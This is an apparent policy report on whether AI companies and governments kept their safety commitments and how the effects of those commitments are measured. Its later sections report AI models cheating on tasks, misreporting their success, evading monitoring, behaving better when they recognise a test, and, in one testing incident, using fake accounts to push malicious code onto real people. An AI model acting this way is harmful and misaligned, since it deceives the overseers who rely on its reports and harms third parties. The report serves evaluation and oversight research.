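Chip-making equipment seems to offer more leverage. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory used with those chips. But ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government some control over who can buy them, and the Dutch government has blocked sales of the most advanced machines to China largely under American pressure. The Netherlands would find it much harder to restrict sales to the United States. Refusing to sell new machines would also take years to have much effect, because the existing ones would keep running.

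Having skilled AI researchers in a country gives its government limited power over their work. Google DeepMind is based in London and recruits worldwide, but Britain can't order the company's researchers to stop work, and they could move to California if it tried. Skilled people matter more when a government can hire them, as the British and Singaporean testing institutes have done.

A trusted testing institute could be especially valuable between rivals. Washington would be reluctant to let Chinese officials test an American model, and Beijing would be reluctant to let American officials test a Chinese one. Both might accept results from a third country such as Singapore, if its testers protected each developer's secrets. Burnham seems to have had a similar role in mind when he named the AI Security Institute as one reason Britain could be an honest broker. Beijing may find that harder to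 believe because Britain belongs to a network that excludes China.

### Countries with no developer

Most countries have no frontier developer, large market or testing institute, but they still need warnings when a model is used against them, safeguards that work in their languages, and access that does not end suddenly.

*AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World* (Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes, 2026), a paper for the Dutch institute Clingendael, suggests that Europe should offer such countries partnerships. These would combine training, help with regulation and auditing, applications for fields like farming and health care, computing infrastructure, and investment in raw materials. The paper names Indonesia, South Africa, India and Brazil as possible partners, some of which have their own AI developers, though not at the frontier. Europe would gain customers and diplomatic support, and its partners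 would depend less on the United States and China.

The plan mainly concerns trade and autonomy, and it recommends adaptable, open models for both reasons. It does less to address severe risks, which open models make harder to manage. A partnership could also help with these risks if it included something like a national incident desk, with staff who know which hospitals and banks to call when a warning arrives.

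A universal agreement gives countries other than the United States and China a vote, which makes it more legitimate, but it may achieve little. A deal between the United States and China alone gives other countries no say, but could reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt them too. Kenya's government, for example, could reasonably prefer a strong agreement it did not help write to a weak one it did. It would have a better reason to accept such a deal if the deal gave it a right to be warned and let its testers take part.

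An agreement on training does not need all these countries yet, because few places have enough chips. Dutch MPs cited estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, that the United States had about 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Europe about 5 per cent. Aerdts traced the figures to an article from June 2025 and had nothing more recent. If the figures are still roughly right, China and everyone else share the remaining 15 per cent or so.

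But the number of countries that matter will grow. In the earlier example, a training run that needs 29,000 chips today would need only 1,100 after three years of better methods, and dozens of countries could host that many. AI developers may then choose countries whose rules suit them. Shipowners register a large share of the world's fleet in Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands partly for this reason. A club that wants to prevent the same thing with AI has a few years to make joining attractive.

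### Does anything work without Washington and Beijing?

Some measures on AI can work only if the United States and China both take part. Others don't need both countries, although people often say that every AI agreement does.

| Measure | Without the United States | Without China |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the pace of development | No | For a while, if the American lead is long enough |
| Checks on large training runs | Hardly, since most chips are there | Partly |
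| Tests before a model goes on sale | Yes, in a large market such as the EU | Yes, in the same markets |
| Tests of open-weight models | Yes | Yes |
| Incident warnings | Partly; American developers often know first | Partly; the same is true of Chinese developers |
| Emergency plans and drills | Yes | Yes |

Governments have already made progress without the United States, China, or both. The Network tested AI agents without either country, and the European Commission did not need permission from the US government to question OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. These measures would not stop a race, but they would help countries find dangerous models and respond to attacks.

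Which countries take part matters most for limits on the pace of AI development. Twenty-one governments could ban self-improving AI without slowing any leading developer. A coalition without the United States could inspect at most about a fifth of the world's AI computing power, and less if China also stayed out.

The United States and China do not have to act at the same time. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and the two countries each produce three generations of models a year, which makes the American lead one and a half generations. If the United States imposed a 60-day wait of the kind Amodei proposes, and its developers slowed to two generations a year, China would gain one generation a year and catch up after 18 months. The United States could use that time to find out whether its safeguards work and to negotiate with China, and could end the wait if the talks failed.

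How much the United States can slow down depends on the size of its lead. If the lead is only two months, or half a model generation, China would catch up in six months. Trump cites the American lead as his reason for not slowing down, but if the country really is ahead "by a lot", it can slow down with less risk of losing its lead than if the race were close.

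## Whether the commitments are kept

Even an agreement among the right countries and companies achieves little unless they keep it. *Compliance* means doing what was promised, whatever the effect. A company that promised to publish a safety framework complies by publishing one, even if the framework is poor.

Researchers who have scored AI companies' promises found that the leading developers keep many of them, especially those that require little of them. But several developers have weakened the most demanding promise, to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

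### How to score a promise

Researchers score a promise by splitting it into acts that an outsider can check and grading the public evidence for each act. A second person grades the evidence independently. Wang, Huang and colleagues used this method in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) to score the eight promises that the Biden White House obtained from companies in 2023 and 2024. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions.

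One promise, to research AI's risks to society, included a commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams". Because "empower" is vague, the researchers had to choose a test. A company passed if it publicly identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection AI passed.

If the scorers had asked only whether a company had a safety team, OpenAI would presumably have passed, and its score for the whole promise would have risen from 75 to 100 per cent without any change at the company. If the promise had been to "give the safety team the power to delay a release", the scorers could have looked for a document granting that power, without having to decide what the promise meant.

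Two of the researchers scored every company on every question and agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent, which they call substantial agreement. Two people choosing yes or no by coin flip would agree on about half the scores, so the researchers got only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. They attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the promises, and they settled the remaining 117 scores by discussion.

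Vague verbs also matter when scorers use a graded scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent and gave "we may consider" a lower mark than "we will". A company that writes that it may consider pausing development when its safeguards fail can comply by discussing a pause and then carrying on, which would break its commitment if it had written that it will pause.

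### The promises to the White House

Sixteen companies had made the White House promises by July 2024, when Apple joined. Wang and colleagues scored the companies on evidence that they had kept these promises, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of that year. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, although Apple had joined only five months before the end of the period.

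| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Use red teams to find models' weaknesses | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

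The highest average is partly due to companies that made no audio or images, which passed automatically. The eight that did averaged 84 per cent, still the best result. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would have done anyway to attract customers.

The companies' average score was lowest for the promise to protect their model weights, but the exact figure is uncertain. It is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results, because Palantir has zero for this promise in the text but full marks in the score table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies published nothing that showed how they protected their weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

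The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes advice on meeting such commitments. The commitments also suited its members better. Some of the other companies hardly develop models of their own, so a promise to guard model weights made little sense for them.

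### The Seoul safety frameworks

The Seoul summit promise to publish a safety framework is easier to assess because it has a deadline and anyone can see whether a framework was published. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not kept it.

METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows why some counts of companies without a framework give six instead of eight. The Chinese companies, Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Neither document was a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models, so eight is the better figure.

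The latest full count dates from December 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rechecked seven of the 20 signatories using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not published a framework 16 months after the deadline.

Some of the others may have had little to write about. For example, Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff two months before Inflection signed. Mistral and Z.ai don't have that excuse, because they were still releasing new models.

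Publishing a framework was only the first of the Seoul promises. METR also checked what the 12 frameworks contained in December 2025, and its findings can be set against all 20 signatories:

| What the company has published | Signatories, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
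| Conditions for halting both | 6 |

The Seoul text asks companies to stop both development and deployment if they cannot make a model safe enough. Fewer than a third of the signatories had put both commitments into their own policies: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, four of those six (all but G42 and Microsoft) have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

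Compliance with China's own industry commitments is also patchy. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations.

### Where the raters disagree

Some researchers rate the quality of companies' safety work as well as whether companies kept a particular promise. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI used 65 criteria to compare the 12 frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and no company scored above 34 per cent. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from any of the 12 frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting measures already in other companies' frameworks.

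The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on a broader set of 37 indicators, including test results, lawsuits over harm to users, protection for whistleblowers and military work. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies, each expert covering the areas they knew best.

| Company | White House promises kept (to end of 2024) | Quality of written framework (2025) | Overall safety practice (June 2026) |
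|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not rated |
| G42 | Did not sign | 24% | Not rated |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | No framework | F |

The percentages in different columns are not comparable because each study used its own standard. The rankings are more informative. All three studies rank Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two, which suggests that their lead does not depend on the method.

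Below them, the rankings differ. Stelling and colleagues rate Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute puts DeepMind well ahead, as does AI Lab Watch, which gave DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues say they assessed only the written frameworks. Meta's framework describes in more detail how a model could lead to a catastrophe, while DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other raters also counted safety research and reports on individual models, where DeepMind does better.

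Both sets of ratings have weaknesses. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third in SaferAI's ranking, although the paper discloses this and gives reasons for every score. The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call the institute organised to prohibit superintelligence, but a company could refuse without breaking any promise.

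Some low scores reflect a disagreement about risk. Cohere came last in Stelling and colleagues' ranking, with 8 per cent. Its framework leaves out the risks of models acting on their own or copying themselves because, Cohere says, studies of these risks lack mature methods and don't clearly explain how harm would occur. Cohere may be wrong, but unlike most companies, it explains why it leaves risks out.

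### What public evidence misses

A score based on public evidence measures what a company has both done and disclosed. A company that keeps 70 per cent of its promises and publishes proof of three quarters of those will score about 53 per cent, the average in the White House study. A company that keeps 53 per cent of its promises and publishes proof of all of those will get the same score.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Only one of the eight White House promises, the one about public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a full description of how a company protects its model weights could help thieves. Some companies named in the Seoul counts may also be doing more than they disclose. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it may have sent regulators a framework that the public has not seen. DeepSeek, which signed the Chinese commitments, has reportedly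 tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results, as Zhang and colleagues note.

Companies' own accounts of whether they kept their commitments can be too generous. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting, but not as sharing information with other companies or governments, which was supposed to go beyond what was public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

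Anthropic maintains a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each, so critics can argue about particular actions. Wang and colleagues suggest that all companies publish a similar page six months after making a commitment. If some details are too sensitive to publish, an outside inspector could review them and confirm only that the company had acted.

### Having a policy and following it

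xAI's framework committed the company to sharing the results of its evaluations, but xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues give this as an example of why a good written policy may earn a company more credit than it deserves. Their method would give full marks for a promise that the company never kept.

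The Future of Life Institute's table on the Seoul commitments also records how far each company has implemented its framework. It lists those of Anthropic and Meta as "substantially implemented" and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. However, Anthropic's status comes from its own answers to a questionnaire. The institute says it cannot independently verify what companies tell it, so a company that answers "in progress" may just be more candid than one that reports substantial implementation.

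Whether a company followed its policy can depend on when testing took place. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its model was complete only after a period of broad internal use. That was in time if "deploying" means releasing a model to the public, but too late if it includes broad use by staff, although OpenAI may have done its own tests earlier. The broader meaning makes more sense after the incidents of 2026, in which models did damage before release.

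The embedded evaluators who began work at Anthropic in September 2026 should be able to settle more of these questions, because they can compare written procedures with what staff actually did. The index predates their work. California's SB 53 adds a legal incentive, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

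### When companies rewrite the policy

A company can also stay compliant with its policy by changing it. The best-known case is Anthropic, which in February 2026 narrowed its promise to pause because it did not want to be bound to pause alone. METR's policy director, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. He feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which the danger grows too gradually for any single step to make anyone stop.

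Anthropic probably did not break the Seoul commitments, which let companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly. Someone counting published frameworks would have marked Anthropic as compliant before and after the revision, even though its central promise had shrunk. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic its top score for the older version.

xAI's case was more troubling. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded them on hacking tests, and the final framework, published in August 2025, omitted the thresholds. Outsiders could no longer use them to show that a model had exceeded the company's limits, though this does not prove that xAI removed them because of the test results.

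The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions, Google DeepMind has in effect dropped earlier pause commitments, and Meta has weakened its own. Axios concludes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting alternative.

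A promise that depends on what competitors do is harder to score. To judge whether a company should have stopped, a scorer has to know what its competitors were doing, and much of that is secret.

Revisions can also make a framework stronger. Google DeepMind's later version covers manipulation, models that pursue the wrong goals, and risks from internal use. Meta added provisions on loss of control and a promise to publish a description of how its models should behave. The institute moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth, though its reviewers criticised the company for retreating from its commitment on pauses. A single overall grade can obscure the fact that a company has added several modest duties while dropping a more demanding one.

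The fairest way to assess a company that has revised its policy is to score it against both the policy in force when it made the promise and the current one. If it passes only under the current policy, readers can see that the revision made the difference and judge the reasons for it. This requires old versions and a record of changes, which Stelling and colleagues found companies did not always provide. SB 53 should help, because it requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

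### Whether governments kept theirs

Governments also made promises at the summits, and the same method can be used to check whether they kept them. They have done best at setting up institutions and publishing reports.

| Promise | Kept? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| British and American testing institutes (2023) | Yes | Both have dropped "safety" from their names but still test models |
| An international scientific report (2023) | Yes | Two full editions and two shorter updates |
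| Outside tests of new frontier models (2023) | Partly | Some tests before release, but access is voluntary |
| A network of institutes (2024) | Yes | Renamed in 2025; no published joint test since July 2025 |
| A role in identifying thresholds for severe risk (2024) | Little to show | No common thresholds; companies still set their own |

The scientific report is the clearest success. Bengio and colleagues published two updates between its two full editions because the field was moving too fast for an annual report. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management.

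Renaming an institute does not break a promise if the institute keeps doing the work. The lack of new joint tests is a more serious sign of retreat. But the governments never promised a particular number, so it is hard to show that they broke a commitment, just as the vague word "empower" makes this hard to show for companies.

The White House did even less to check the promises it collected from companies in 2023. Wang and colleagues found that it created no way to monitor them or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI but left the companies' promises in place. Under their terms, the promises last until regulations on the same subjects take effect. In many areas, companies are therefore still supposed to be keeping them, but no official is responsible for checking whether they do.

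Trump's own accord with six companies could avoid this outcome if the AI task force that negotiated its deadlines published which companies had met them. If the companies also followed Wang and colleagues' advice to report after six months, the public would have their reports by the end of March 2027.

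## How the effect on safety is measured

A company can keep a commitment without making anyone safer. The *impact* of a commitment is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. To estimate impact, researchers have to choose what kind of result to look for and judge how much of it would have happened anyway.

### Four levels of result

| Level | Example | What researchers can measure | How the measure can mislead |
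|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A declaration, a safety framework, a law | Whether it exists and what it says | A document may change nothing |
| Behaviour | A company tests a model for longer or delays a release | Days of access, flaws fixed, releases delayed | Much of the evidence is secret |
| Model outcome | Models cheat less or are harder to misuse | Failure rates in tests and in real use | Models may recognise a test |
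| Risk | A catastrophe becomes less likely | Mostly expert judgement | Catastrophes are too rare to count |

Progress at one level may not lead to progress at the next. A developer might test a model for two more weeks, find a flaw and release the model anyway. Its models might also misbehave half as often but become able to do ten times as much damage, so the overall risk could still rise.

### What would have happened anyway

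Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, three (15 per cent) already had a safety framework before the summit in May 2024: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. By December 2025, 12 (60 per cent) had one.

Some of these companies might have published a framework without the pledge, because customers asked for one or rivals had one. Suppose that the share of similar non-signatories with a published framework rose by 25 points over the same period (an invented figure, because nobody has measured the real one). If the signatories would have followed the same trend without the pledge, then the pledge accounts for only 20 of the 45 points, or four companies, and the other five would have published anyway.

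A good comparison group is hard to find. Most leading Western developers signed, so the companies that didn't are mainly Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which work under different laws, and small ones with no frontier models. Companies also chose whether to sign, and those that did may already have been planning a framework.

The comparison can also understate the pledge's effect. If some outsiders published because the signatories had made publishing normal, part of the outsiders' 25-point rise also came from the pledge. If imitation explained 10 of those points, the pledge's effect on the signatories would be 45 − 15, or 30 points. With only 20 signatories, one more or one fewer of them publishing changes the result by five points.

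The size of the rise also depends on the starting date. Counted from November 2023, when only Anthropic had a framework, it is 55 points. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks after the Bletchley summit, so that earlier summit may account for part of the rise.

In this case, timing is better evidence of the deadline's effect than any available comparison group. Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, and the deadline was the 10th. A general industry trend is very unlikely to have produced that cluster. The deadline evidently affected when these companies published, though some might still have published later without it.

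Timing can also be evidence that an agreement did not cause a safety measure. When Anthropic announced METR's access in October 2026, it mentioned both its own earlier pledge and the White House accord. But Accenture had begun its evaluation work on 18 September, 11 days before the companies signed the accord, so the accord did not prompt that work unless Anthropic was acting in anticipation of it.

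### Promises that became law

Parts of the Seoul commitments now have counterparts in law. New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice all call on large developers to write down how they manage severe risks. The promise to stop if risks are too high has been adopted less widely. Under the EU's code, signatories may go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, but SB 53 has no such rule.

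The Seoul summit accounts for at most part of this. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature noted that publishing frameworks was already a voluntary practice among major developers, but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. The summit helped to spread that practice, which Anthropic had started in 2023. The EU's institutions had settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, five months before the summit, so Seoul can at most have influenced how the code spelled out duties that were already coming.

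These are still outputs, and there are few of them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management initiatives were voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions were beginning to write such practices into law.

### What developers changed after tests

Government testing has had the clearest effects on company behaviour. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported that government testers had found a way round its safeguards serious enough to make it restructure them. These changes are fairly easy to attribute to the testing, because the testers reported a specific flaw and a specific repair followed. But both accounts come from the companies, which have less reason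 to publicise flaws they didn't fix.

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model a hacking exercise with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute published its findings in August, and Anthropic published its own investigation in October. One resulting change is that the institute no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber testing.

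Private reviewers have also had some effect. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of "very low" risk from automated research, and expected the company to revise its public report. A revision would improve the report, which is another output, but would not change the model.

Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to work on safety after the year's incidents. This was the largest change in behaviour, and it may have had little to do with commitments. The incidents are the obvious explanation, although companies without safety teams and written policies might have reacted more slowly.

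Both companies have also let in outside evaluators. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns in its title against using the number of evaluators as a measure of progress. Access provides evidence about safety only when the evaluators find something out.

### How often models misbehave

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of how models behave on its safety tests. One of the 17 tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The results include:

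| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All four developers signed both the Seoul commitments and the White House accord, so signing cannot explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent. Google's models alone cover most of that range. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Of these three companies, only Moonshot did not sign in Seoul, and a single non-signatory is too few for a comparison with the signatories.

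The figures do not show that the pledges failed, either. Every model might have cheated more without them, and the pledges were mainly about severe harm. Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical weapons measure something closer to what the companies promised in Seoul. In those tests, a single attempt had a 1.4 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 per cent chance on Gemini 4 Neon.

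Small differences between models' scores mean little. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, which almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. The ranking also depends on the test. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions planted by attackers. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it sells private ones to developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined the board of OpenAI, whose model ranked first. Gray Swan publishes its results and methods but keeps the test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them.

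Cheating rates also depend heavily on instructions. Kouremetis (2026, *Every Model Cheats*) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and checked the records of all 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, the models cheated 33.0 per cent of the time. When the instructions listed forbidden acts and warned that cheating meant failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more. A government that changed its instructions between two annual tests could therefore report that cheating had fallen by almost three quarters even if no developer had improved its model.

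The measured rate of cheating also depends on how well it is detected. The UK AI Security Institute uses another model to review what each tested model did and flag cheating. Because this monitor misses some cases, the institute treats its results as minimum estimates. If a better monitor doubled the number of cases found, the models would appear to have got worse even if their behaviour had not changed.

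Models may also behave well because they know they are being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves 20 per cent of the time in real use, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises four tests in five, its measured rate will be 4 per cent. A developer could then report a fivefold improvement over a model that misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises no tests.

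Records of real use avoid much of this problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents for programming. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 per cent, or roughly 170 sessions each. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the research group Transluce's own work, so they may not represent all users. Repeating the study each year on comparable sessions would still be a better guide than most tests to whether models are improving.

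### Whether severe harm has become less likely

Nobody can observe any catastrophes the summits prevented, and the absence of an AI catastrophe in the three years since Bletchley is only weak evidence that they worked. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe was 5 per cent a year without the summits and half that with them. The chance of three years without a catastrophe would be 86 per cent without the summits (0.95^3) and 93 per cent with them (0.975^3).

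Estimates of severe risk have to rest on argument instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. It also lists ways the case could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the overall rating for this risk rose from "very low" in the company's previous report to "low". The rise is bad news about the models, but it is mildly encouraging about the reports because it shows that their ratings can go up.

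Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the claim for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. (They worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.)

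It matters why a risk is low, because some reasons are temporary. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 10 per cent chance that it would try if it could, and a 50 per cent chance that safeguards would then fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in 2,000. If the next model is 50 per cent likely to be capable and nothing else changes, the risk becomes one in 40. Safety commitments are supposed to make models less likely to try and safeguards less likely to fail, or to make a company stop when a model is too likely to be capable. METR's finding suggests that in mid-2026 the risk was low mainly because models were unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe.

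Evaluators are also finding it harder to measure how capable models are. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged from this and other evidence that the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

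### Did the summits achieve anything?

Sceptics can point out that no summit produced a binding limit on any model, and that companies still set their own thresholds. Ritchie and colleagues record that by mid-2025 even the British government elected in 2024 had not kept its promise to regulate frontier development. The calls for binding rules in 2026 followed a series of incidents, which fits Chatham House's view that rapid progress may need a crisis.

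Defenders reply that governments already had help available when the incidents came. The British institute had staff who could test Mythos 5 and recognise what it was doing. The scientific report gave ministers a common account of the risks, and the Network had already worked out how to make test results comparable. Building these things during an emergency would have taken months.

Some of these developments would probably have happened without the summits. The British government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and later turned it into the institute. The American institute came out of President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The summits probably gave these bodies more prominence and better access to companies and foreign partners. It is easier to credit the summits with the scientific report, because it needed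 a mandate from many governments at once, and with the safety frameworks that companies hurried to publish before the Paris deadline.

Defenders of the summits are right that the meetings produced useful outputs and some changes in behaviour. The sceptics' best evidence is that no effect on model outcomes or risk is visible so far, and they are right about that too. But their claim that the summits achieved little fits the later meetings much better than the first two, because almost everything the defenders cite dates from Bletchley or Seoul. Paris mattered to safety mainly as a deadline, and New Delhi has produced even less that can be measured.

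### Measures that could show failure

Cotra complains that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly prove or disprove. Governments could ask for such claims and hold their own programmes to the same standard by deciding in advance what would count as failure. The levels below are only suggestions.

| Level | Measure | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
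| Output | Share of frontier developers with a published duty to stop | The share falls from one year to the next |
| Behaviour | Share of new frontier models that government testers had for at least 30 days before release | Less than half |
| Behaviour | Share of serious flaws fixed before release, as confirmed by the testers who found them | Less than 90 per cent |
| Model outcome | Rate of serious misbehaviour in secret tests and in samples of real use | Neither rate falls in two years, or only the test rate does |
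| Risk | Independent reviewers' estimate with current safeguards, and with safeguards removed | The two estimates are nearly the same |

The last row would address METR's finding directly. If the reviewers' estimate of the risk hardly changed when the safeguards were removed, the safeguards would be contributing little, even if the risk was low. The estimates would still be judgements, so the reviewers should also forecast events that happen often enough to check, such as how many times agents will break out of tests in the next six months. If a reviewer's forecasts were badly wrong, their estimates about catastrophes would deserve less trust.

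Governments could also create the comparison group that the Seoul pledge lacked. They could introduce an extra round of testing for less capable models and choose at random which to test first. Limiting the experiment to these models matters because governments might not want to leave a dangerous model untested. If the models tested first had fewer serious flaws after release than those still waiting, the testing would be the likely reason. With only a few dozen models, the experiment would detect only large effects.

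Incident counts need particular care because better detection raises them. Inspectors could measure detection by staging harmless breaches at each company, without warning its monitoring staff, and counting how many the staff catch. Suppose a company catches 40 per cent of staged breaches in the first year and reports 40 real ones, then catches 80 per cent in the second year and reports 60. If it detects real breaches at the same rate as staged ones, the true number fell from about 100 to 75, even though reports rose by half.
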